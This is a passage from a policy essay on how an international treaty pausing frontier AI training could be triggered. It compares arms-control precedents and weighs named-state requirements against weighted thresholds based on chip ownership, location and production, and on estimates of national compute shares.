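The Chemical Weapons Convention gives this reply some support. When it entered into force, an international inspection body began operating in The Hague, and each party had 30 days to declare its weapons and related facilities. An early AI treaty could require similar declarations of data centres. Inspectors would gain practice on the members' chips, and the resulting records would make it easier to calculate shares of compute for a later, more demanding trigger. This argument does not depend on the first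 members having much compute, though inspectors would learn little from members that had none.

The evidence that a small treaty changes the behaviour of powerful outsiders is weaker. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the nuclear ban treaty's review conference had influenced nuclear-armed states. According to WPXI, she cited a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French law on compensation for test victims. Both came during the conference or within about a week of it, and the treaty's parties had made victims a central issue. But Parke campaigns for the treaty, and both measures concern past harm. The conference's own declaration expressed alarm that nuclear arsenals were being modernised.

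Norm-building is also a poor defence of Miotti's trigger, because under the draft, restraint would begin before the institution that verifies it exists. The nuclear ban could prohibit weapons immediately because its first members had none. A country like Arden, which has some large data centres, would make a real sacrifice under a similar prohibition on AI. A pause treaty that starts with few members would therefore do better to begin with reporting and inspections and add the pause later.

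### Where a number is useful

Twenty or thirty ratifications could bring that first stage into force. That would be enough to pay for an inspectorate and would not expose any state to a one-sided pause. The first stage might also attract large states that were undecided about the pause itself. In 1997 the American government wanted a seat on the council before others settled how the chemical weapons ban would work, and governments might feel the same about a body that was about to define how to measure AI compute. They would first have to believe that the body will matter, and the slow progress of the Council of Europe's convention gives some reason to doubt that they would.

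The pause itself needs a condition that depends on which states have joined, plus a minimum number of states. The minimum would add legitimacy and also reduce the number of places where AI companies could train outside the pause. Companies can build new data centres abroad, and if only the countries with the most compute today had to join, well over a hundred others could still host training. Each extra ratification removes one of these places, though a head count gives Tuvalu the same weight as a country with cheap electricity and room for a million chips. A minimum between forty and sixty, which is ordinary for a UN treaty, seems about right. A much higher one would give reluctant governments more chances to delay the pause without making its members much safer.

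## Should the United States and China be required by name?

Requiring ratification by named states is the most direct way to make a trigger depend on who has joined. If even one named state has not ratified, the treaty stays out of force, even if every other country has.

The argument for requiring the United States and China by name is that a pause without either one would leave the most dangerous competitor free to continue. If China stayed out, the United States would be giving away its lead, which may be only about six months according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). So neither government has much reason to accept a pause that doesn't bind the other, and Arden has little reason to accept one that leaves out either. Naming both states gives the depositary a rule it can apply by checking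 a register for two entries.

### Three required governments: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allowed states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons, while its other parties promised not to acquire any. It was to enter into force once its three depositary governments (the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union) and forty other signatories had ratified it, according to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1969), East Germany's law gazette. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's notice *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The United States and the Soviet Union both deposited their ratifications on the day it entered into force, so neither had to join before the other.

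The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without two of the five nuclear-weapon states. China called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign. France also declined, but promised to behave exactly like the states that joined, according to a museum page called *In the World*. Both joined in 1992. If all five had been required to join before the treaty took effect, it might have been delayed by 22 years, although China and France might have behaved differently if they had held a veto.

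The three governments whose ratification the NPT required had to give up little. They had sponsored the treaty and kept their nuclear weapons, while states without such weapons made the main sacrifice. An AI pause would require the greatest sacrifice from the countries it most needs to include. The NPT is therefore an encouraging precedent for the form of the clause, but a poor guide to how quickly a pause treaty could satisfy that clause.

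### Forty-four names: the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force 180 days after the 44 states it lists have ratified it. A Canadian government page, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, explains that the drafters wanted to include every country with a nuclear power or research reactor. Seventy-one states signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

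Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It has 179 parties but lacks ratification by nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

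In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. President Obama said in 2009 that he would pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but according to the Arms Control Association he did not. If a pause treaty requires the United States by name and goes through the same procedure, 34 of the 100 senators could keep the pause from starting in any country.

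Russia's reversal shows that a required state can also withdraw its ratification before the treaty enters into force. Moscow said it was mirroring the American position, and as a signatory it still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. For a pause, the United States and China could avoid this problem by depositing their ratifications together, as Washington and Moscow did in 1970.

A shorter list would not have brought the test ban into force. Of the nine listed states whose ratification is missing, seven have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to. If the drafters had listed only today's nine nuclear-armed states, only the British and French ratifications would be in place. The longer list added just two more obstacles, Egypt and Iran. If the treaty had named no states, it would have entered into force long ago, but it would have bound mainly countries that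 were never going to test a bomb.

### What the test ban has achieved without being in force

Signatures alone were enough to set up an institution. Eight weeks after the treaty opened, the signatories created a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, and its staff started work in March 1997. Their main task was to build a network of stations that detect explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere and sample the air for radioactive particles. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some are in the United States and China, which have not ratified the treaty, including one in China that the commission certified in 2025.

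Testing has also become rare. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told the UN General Assembly that states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty does not account for all of the decline, since the United States had stopped full-scale testing in 1992, four years before the treaty existed. The restraint is also fragile, as both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Until the treaty is in force, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, so they hold practice exercises instead. The next full field exercise, in Namibia, will be the first since 2014.

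A pause treaty should set up a body like the Preparatory Commission. The United States and China could sign without waiting for a legislature, and the commission could then start registering chips and developing inspection methods. This might work even better than starting inspections after twenty or thirty ratifications, because the two most important countries could take part from the beginning.

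This informal restraint would be harder to copy for AI. Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, but nobody can tell from abroad what the chips in a data centre are computing. Nuclear states that stopped testing kept their arsenals, whereas an AI company that stops training falls further behind every month that its rivals continue. Governments seem unlikely to observe an AI pause for decades while they wait for the last listed country to join.

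### A draft agreement built around two governments

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from two inspectors present at the data centre, one American and one Chinese.

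An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that tracks chips and sets standards. Other countries could join the agreement and propose amendments, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

The draft includes a possible route to this agreement, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

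- In stage one, the two governments renounce the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin to track chips and research.
- In stage two, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs.
- In stage three, they negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
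- The full agreement begins in stage four. Stages five and six cover the research that would make superintelligence safe, and then its introduction.

An activation condition would belong at the start of stage four, but the draft does not seem to have one. MIRI's *Summary* describes all fifteen articles, and none covers entry into force. The last covers withdrawal and duration. Yet important deadlines depend on the date of entry into force. Parties would then have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and the first review conference would follow after three years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also has no entry-into-force clause. It would create a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council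 would take most decisions by majority, so the United States and China could be outvoted.

If only the United States and China negotiated the MIRI agreement, the gap would do little harm, because the legal presumption of unanimous consent would require both to ratify anyway. But if thirty governments negotiated it, the same presumption would give each of them a veto. A sentence requiring ratification by the two council members would prevent this. It would have no downside, because the approval system cannot work without both of them.

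Requiring only the United States and China may still not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that a bilateral deal without global enforcement would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They think an American and Chinese coalition could draw in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that were reluctant. This is plausible, but if the trigger required only these two countries, the pause would begin before anyone knew whether the others would join.

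### Who else belongs on the list?

Each added name is another state that can block the treaty. If each listed state had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 90 percent for a list of two, 77 percent for a list of five and 10 percent for a list of forty-four. The odds for a long list may be better than this, because governments watch one another and their decisions are not independent. But adding a state can't raise the chance that every listed state ratifies, so the treaty should name a state only if the pause would be unsafe without that state.

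After the United States and China, the strongest candidates to be required by name are the countries that supply AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. South Korean companies are leading makers of the memory the chips need, and Japan supplies equipment and materials. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the main processing components.

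Whether these suppliers need to be on the list depends on what the treaty stops. If it stops large training runs, a supplier outside it could sell chips to a new rival, but the rival would still have to build data centres and learn to train advanced models. The parties would probably have time to respond with export controls or sanctions. If the treaty instead stops the production of advanced chips, as some researchers proposed in October 2026, the suppliers themselves have to act, and ratification by the United States and China would not be nearly enough.

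China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a state, because it regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a trilateral agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A pause treaty could require that inspectors be at work in specified chip factories before the pause begins, without mentioning Taiwan's status.

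Countries that host large clusters are poor candidates for a fixed list, because a company can build a data centre in a country that had none when the negotiators finished the text. A host may also have little control over foreign-owned chips in its territory.

### Names or a criterion?

Instead of naming states, drafters can write a criterion that picks them out. The test ban used a criterion and also listed the resulting 44 states in an annex. They were the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the IAEA's tables of countries with reactors. A government may find it easier to accept being listed because it has a reactor than because its rivals distrust it.

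A criterion with a fixed date soon becomes outdated. The NPT still recognises only states that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, although India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since. Similarly, a list of countries based on the largest AI training runs of 2026 might be outdated by 2029.

Drafters could leave the list of states open, for instance by requiring ratification by every state where a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The list would then include countries that pass this threshold later, but developers do not always disclose the size of their training runs, so governments could disagree about which countries belonged on it. A country could also pass the threshold shortly before the last ratification and gain a veto over a pause that was about to begin.

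Naming the United States and China is better than relying on a criterion, because any sensible criterion would include them and naming them removes the need to measure anything. For other countries a criterion makes more sense. It could be a weighted threshold, which can make a country's participation necessary without naming it.

### Living with a veto

The main objection to naming states is that each named state can block the treaty forever. This is less of a problem than it seems when the pause needs that state. In the version of the ten-state example with one large leader, the smaller states are worse off if they pause without the leader, so its veto blocks only a treaty they would not want.

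However, a veto gives its holder bargaining power. In that example, the leader gains 2 from a universal pause and the other nine gain a total of 63, so the leader can refuse to ratify until the others offer it part of their gain. China might ask for an end to restrictions on chip exports, or the United States might ask for trade concessions. With two veto-holders, each may wait for the other to settle first.

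One remedy is to let the states that have ratified waive the requirement. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, set demanding conditions for taking effect but allowed each state to waive them for itself. The treaty took effect early among the states that did so, while Brazil and Chile ratified but were not bound until they issued waivers in 1994. Individual waivers would suit a pause better than a majority vote, which could force Arden to stop while China continued. But the possibility of a waiver weakens the trigger. The leader in the example does best if the others pause without it, so it has a reason to stay out if it thinks they might go ahead. Waiving ratification by suppliers or smaller AI powers is therefore safer than waiving ratification by the United States or China.

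A fallback date, after which the treaty can take effect without the missing state, has the same weakness, because a reluctant government can wait for that date. The test ban treaty took a milder approach by letting the states that had ratified call conferences to speed up ratification if it was not in force after three years. They have held fourteen, but the conferences cannot remove a state from the list of required ratifiers. A pause treaty could go further and let inspections and reporting begin on the fallback date, but not the pause itself.

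Provisional application could also shorten the wait if the American and Chinese governments began applying the treaty at the same time, while their ratifications were pending. If either stopped applying it, the other would be free to resume training. The main risks to each would be secret cheating and whatever its rival could do before its own training restarted. The American president would also need authority under domestic law to halt companies' training runs, which may be hard to obtain from a Congress that has not yet accepted the treaty.

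### Washington and Beijing since September 2026

Neither government has offered to accept such a clause, but during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This seems to be mostly a difference of vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

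Their positions on slowing down are less compatible. According to Arab48's Arabic-language report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), before the summit Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development, though he said the authorities could intervene when necessary. China, the report says, stressed keeping advanced systems under human control. That doesn't commit China to slowing down either, since a government can insist on human control and still train models as fast as it can.

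The White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would qualify. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules would also help with a pause, which depends on governments knowing what their own companies are doing.

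On 11 November, the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had been established. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A channel between officials belongs to the second of MIRI's stages, but neither government's published account of the summit agreement mentions that stage's yearly reports or warnings of large training runs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

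## Which quantity should a compute or chip threshold count?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a weighted threshold for entry into force. According to UNEP's *Article 16*, it needed ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 or ninety days after these conditions were met, whichever was later. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

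Consumption suited the trigger because the protocol also restricted it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (FCDO, 1990) required each party to hold its yearly consumption of the main group of substances to the 1986 level, starting in the seventh month after entry into force. A later step halved that level, and the parties could cancel this step only by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of their total consumption. The trigger, the limits and this vote therefore all used the same kind of statistic. Only a few chemical companies made the substances, so governments knew where to get the figures.

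The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 60 had a consumption of 50 tonnes. This formula subtracted each traded tonne from the exporter's figure and added it to the importer's, so it counted only once.

For AI chips, the same formula gives the number of chips newly installed in a country each year. This leaves out chips installed in earlier years, which can still train models. It also does not account for remote use. A developer can train a model in a data centre on another continent, whereas a spray can has to be where its user is.

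A state's weight in the trigger should reflect what its ratification would stop. If the treaty bans large training runs, the weight should reflect the training capacity the state could shut down. If the treaty bans the manufacture of certain chips, the weight should reflect the state's ability to stop their production.

### One data centre under each rule

Suppose a data centre in a Gulf state has 100,000 H100-equivalents. An American company owns it, a Taiwanese factory made its chips to an American design, and a developer from Arden rents all of it.

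| What the trigger counts | Who gets the credit | Could that government stop training there? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in a state | The Gulf state | Yes, by closing the site |
| Chips owned by a state's companies | The United States | Probably, by giving orders to the owner |
| Chips that a state's companies rent abroad | Arden | Only training by its own developer |
| Capacity in large clusters | The Gulf state, or the United States if ownership decides, and only if the site is above the minimum size | As for location or ownership |
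| Yearly production, by place of fabrication | Taiwan, in the year it made the chips | No |
| Yearly production, by designer | The United States, in the same year | Not as the designer |
| Control of indispensable production steps | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and others | No, but they could stop new chips from reaching it |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) draws a similar distinction for American export controls, between methods that check where a chip is, who acquires or accesses it, and what it is used for. It considers methods that could be working in about a year, and adds that these could help monitor international agreements on AI.

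Counting chips by location best matches governments' legal power, because a government can send inspectors to a building on its territory or cut off its electricity. A location rule would give extra weight to countries with cheap electricity, which attracts data centres. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chips a quarter as efficient as the best ones are still better for running models if electricity costs less than a quarter as much, though this leaves out the price of the chips. A location count would also miss unreported chips. American chips reach China partly through smuggling, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and neither the smugglers nor the buyers are likely to report them.

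Counting chips by owner would increase the weight of the United States, whose cloud companies have data centres in many countries. It would credit the chips to the government that can give orders to the company that owns them. However, if the United States ratified and a Gulf state hosting an American-owned data centre did not, the Gulf state could seize the data centre and start training. Ownership can also be hard to assign when investors from several countries share a site.

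The chips Arden's developer rents should not count toward Arden's weight in the trigger. Counting them would show who is competing to build advanced models, and would favour countries with ambitious developers and few data centres of their own. But if Arden ratified, its developer would have to stop training, and the data centre's owner could then rent the same chips to a developer from a country outside the treaty. Information about hardware choices is also poor, as the title of Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* indicates. The duty to pause should still cover rented chips, because otherwise Arden's developer could move its work to the Gulf and continue training.

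The safest count would treat a chip as inside the pause only if its host state and its owner's state have both ratified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10 million H100-equivalents:

- American companies own 5 million in the United States and 1 million in the Gulf.
- Gulf companies own half a million in the United States.
- Chinese companies own 2 million in China.
- The remaining 1.5 million are in other countries and belong to companies there.

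If the United States and China ratify, they account for 80 percent of the chips by ownership, 75 percent by location, and 70 percent if a chip must meet both tests. An ownership rule with an 80 percent threshold would then start the pause, even though 1 million of the chips it counted were in a state with no duty to stop anyone from using them. The joint rule would count the Gulf data centre only once both the United States and the Gulf state had joined.

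### Only the largest clusters?

A trigger could count only clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. This would give more weight to the United States and China, and less to countries whose chips are spread over many modest data centres. There is some justification for this, because training such models takes a very large number of chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, estimates in Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months.

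The minimum is hard to set. The Gulf data centre would count in full if the minimum were 50,000 H100-equivalents and not at all if it were 150,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that training depends not only on the number of chips but also on how fast they exchange data and read their memory. They would leave these speed measures to secondary checks, because the measures are too complex and variable for a clear trigger. That seems right for an activation condition too, since two suspicious governments could dispute every extra measure.

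Developers may also be able to split a training run between several sites. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that untracked hardware would make this a bigger problem. A trigger should therefore count smaller data centres too, with a minimum size just high enough that the depositary doesn't have to survey university laboratories.

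### Production, from design to memory

Counting yearly chip production is attractive partly because there are very few chip factories. *We Need a Hardware Moratorium Now*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that these factories are also hard to hide, whereas data centres are easy to hide. That is true of small data centres but overstated for a site with 100,000 chips.

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, as MIRI explains in an account of how its agreement would deal with outsiders. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC prints the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines from ASML, which depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

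The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that can feed it data quickly enough. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce this memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify and enforce AI agreements. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and no other company offers it at comparable scale or yield.

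A country's production count depends on which of these steps is used to assign chips to countries. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that "U.S. production" in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading designer. The American figure seems to assign chips to the designer's country, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. If a treaty used the place of fabrication instead, most of that production would count as Taiwanese.

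Setting the threshold as a percentage of chip production adds little when one place makes nearly all the chips. If Taiwan has 90 percent of production, no group without it can exceed 10 percent, so any threshold above 10 percent requires Taiwan to take part. A threshold of 95 percent could still be met without China, if Huawei's output is a fair guide to Chinese production. But ChinaTalk puts China only about six or seven months behind the United States, partly because of American models and chips, which a count of Chinese production would leave out.

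### How much does one indispensable step count?

A state can matter to chip production without making finished chips. The Netherlands would get no credit for fabrication, but without machines from the Dutch company ASML, nobody outside China's domestic industry could equip a new factory for advanced chips. It would be a mistake here to combine several shares by averaging them, as is usually done.

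A coalition's control over chip supply depends on the production step it controls most completely, because every chip needs design, fabrication and memory. Suppose that a coalition controls 60 percent of chip design, 90 percent of fabrication and 30 percent of memory. Outsiders have only 10 percent of fabrication, so they can make at most a tenth of the world's current output, however much memory they have. Averaging the coalition's three shares would give 60 percent, which wrongly suggests that outsiders could still make 40 percent.

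This calculation assumes that outsiders cannot find a substitute or expand their weakest step. Controlling ASML's sales, for example, limits new factories more than existing ones, because machines already delivered keep working for as long as their owners can maintain them. Some chip designs also avoid a step. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip made by Cerebras, an American company, that is the size of a whole silicon wafer, holds 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, and can train models. A treaty that controlled only high-bandwidth memory would not cover this chip.

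China is the most important case, because it is trying to do every step of chipmaking at home. Fithian says in Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's newest still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. So in 2026 a coalition of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could keep China's chip output far below what China wants, but could not cut it to zero. If China joined the coalition, MIRI considers it virtually impossible that any country outside it could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

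The Netherlands and South Korea control some of these steps, which is a strong reason to include them in the treaty but a poor reason to assign them a percentage in the threshold. It is simpler for the activation condition to name the supplier states or, for Taiwan, to require inspectors in its factories.

### The hardwired pause

In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday call their plan a "hardwired pause". They are three of the researchers who proposed the halt in chip production in October 2026. Factories would make inference-only chips instead of training-capable ones. Inference is the use of a finished model, such as to answer a question, while training also changes the model's weights. An inference-only chip could not efficiently perform the operations that training needs.

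In the strictest version, the chip contains one approved model and cannot run another. Taalas, a company in Toronto, already sells something close to this. According to AI Central, its first chip has an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta built permanently into the silicon, and needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Taalas claims the chip is 74 times as fast as one of Nvidia's general-purpose chips, though nobody had published an independent test by March 2026. The model is very small, and at the same density a model with a trillion parameters would take about 125 chips. Such chips become worthless when a better model appears, so they would make more commercial sense during a pause.

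As inference-only chips were produced, owners would retire their older training-capable ones. Whether the pause could last the full ten years would depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Scientists might keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "preserves" for declared research. In the version published by Mint, the three authors admit that the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists.

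The plan's own activation condition names specific countries. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, told Nautilus that the group studied only a case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other is pausing. By the logic of the Montreal Protocol, the natural quantity for such a treaty to count would be a share of the production of training-capable chips. But there are so few producers that a threshold based on this share would be an indirect way of naming them.

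It would also require an agreed definition of "training-capable", which would be hard to write. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warns that a developer could probably convert some of today's inference chips to training without much effort. The market has also been moving toward mixed systems. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia and AMD both announced systems in 2026 in which general-purpose processors process the user's prompt and specialised chips generate the answer. The general-purpose processors can also train models, so a treaty could not exempt the whole system just because its maker sells it for inference. The treaty would need a list of chip types that independent engineers had tested.

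Even a chip that cannot train models may still be harmful. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that developers can reach frontier capabilities without additional training by spending more computation on each answer, and calls this the dominant route at the frontier today. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers it crucial whether developers use the extra computation to serve customers or as part of a training programme. The second use is more worrying for a pause, because developers train models partly by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing what works, and producing the attempts is inference. Flexible inference chips could produce them, leaving less work for a hidden cluster of training-capable chips. A chip with fixed weights would help much less, since it cannot be updated as the model changes.

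This is a reason for a trigger to count all chips except those that run a fixed, approved model. Even that exemption may be too broad if developers have trained a dangerous model before the pause starts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then have to concentrate on inference, and controls on training would matter less.

### Chips already installed

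Chip production determines how many chips there will be, but a pause begins with the chips that already exist. Suppose the world has 100 units of training-capable compute, adds 60 units a year and loses a fifth of its stock each year as chips fail or become obsolete. After three years it would have about 198 units, or about 51 if production stopped today. A state that held 20 of the original units outside the treaty would still have about 10 after three years, even if every chip factory had stopped production on the first day.

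The reverse mistake is at least as serious. Suppose states with 95 of the 100 units join, but the countries that make the chips stay out and sell the next year's 60 units to other outsiders. After one year the members would have 76 units and the outsiders 64. The trigger would have looked very safe when it was met, but within about a year it would no longer protect anyone.

Continued chip production is a problem even if every state has joined. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two powers and finds that as compute grows, they would have less warning of a secret advance, even while both comply. In the example above, a secret project with a fixed share of the world's chips could finish the same training run in about half the time after three years of normal production. After three years without production, it would need almost twice as long, unless its algorithms had improved.

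According to *The Closing Window*, tracking chip production is considerably easier than finding chips that sellers have already distributed. Fithian is more optimistic about finding distributed chips, because businesses that buy expensive equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. Tax records should work well for an American cloud company, but they will not reveal smuggled chips or chips that a government wants to hide, since that government runs its own tax office.

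A pause on training should therefore require both a weighted threshold for installed chips, counting only those whose host and owner have both joined, and the participation of the main chip suppliers. The threshold limits the chips outsiders have when the pause begins, and the suppliers' participation limits how many they can add later. A hardwired pause also needs both requirements. Suppliers would carry out the pause, but for the first few years anyone who wanted to cheat would have to rely mainly on existing chips.

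## How precisely can national shares of AI compute be estimated?

A weighted threshold for installed chips requires a table of each country's share of the world total. Researchers build the public tables by combining company accounts, customs records and satellite images. These tables put about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States and, depending on the method, between 5 and 15 percent in China. The estimates are precise enough to show which countries matter most, but perhaps not whether a coalition has passed 75 percent.

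### Two counts of where the chips are

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of known AI supercomputers as of March 2025, and China had 15 percent. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable AI models, and based these shares on 470 systems. They included only systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they started operating.

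The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe that its overall distribution is still broadly representative, and the accuracy of the estimated shares depends heavily on whether they are right. If the dataset covers 15 percent and nothing is known about the rest, the American share could be anything from 11 to 96 percent. Slightly uneven coverage would also change the estimates. If the researchers found 15 percent of the capacity in most countries but only 10 percent of China's, the true shares would be about 70 percent for the United States and 21 percent for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used similar data on large clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

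A newer count by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, uses customs records and estimates of domestic production, so it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a data centre. According to the institute's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The difference between the two counts is clearer in the combined share of the United States and China, which is 90 percent in the first and 82 percent in the second. A trigger set at 85 percent would therefore be met on the first count but not the second. Part of the gap probably arises because a search for large, well-publicised systems misses many smaller data centres in other countries, while customs officers record shipments to large and small sites alike. The newer count also includes more than a year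 of later deliveries.

### From a sale to a country

Estimates of the world's total AI compute usually start with chip sales. Suppose a designer reports $10 billion in revenue from a chip that sells for an average of $40,000. It has sold 250,000 chips, and if each does 2.5 times the work of an H100, they add 625,000 H100-equivalents. If the average price was $35,000 instead, that figure would be 14 percent higher. Designers often do not publish exact sales, so analysts estimate both the price and the mix of models. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch used this method to put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

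Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, but it omits chips from smaller firms. Chips also take time to install after delivery, so cumulative sales exceed working capacity. Sales data do include chips that a search for data centres could miss because their owners say little about them. For example, Google rarely publicises where it uses its own AI chips, called TPUs, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

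The next step is to assign the chips to buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is a minimum for American ownership, since other American companies also own chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are located.

If a trigger counts a chip only when its host state and its owner's state have both ratified, separate tables of owners and locations are not enough to calculate the share of chips that count. Suppose the five companies own 71 percent of all chips and the United States hosts 72 percent. The share that is both owned by those companies and hosted in the United States could be anywhere from 43 percent (71 + 72 − 100) to 71 percent. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, but a treaty would need a list of sites with the owner of each.

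Bookkeeping also causes errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in which it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", adding about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total. If a coalition held 15 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, an extra million in the world total would lower its apparent share from 75 to 71 percent. Epoch found and published the mistake itself, but it would be a problem if a depositary found a similar one a week after announcing that the pause had begun.

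### Following the chips through customs

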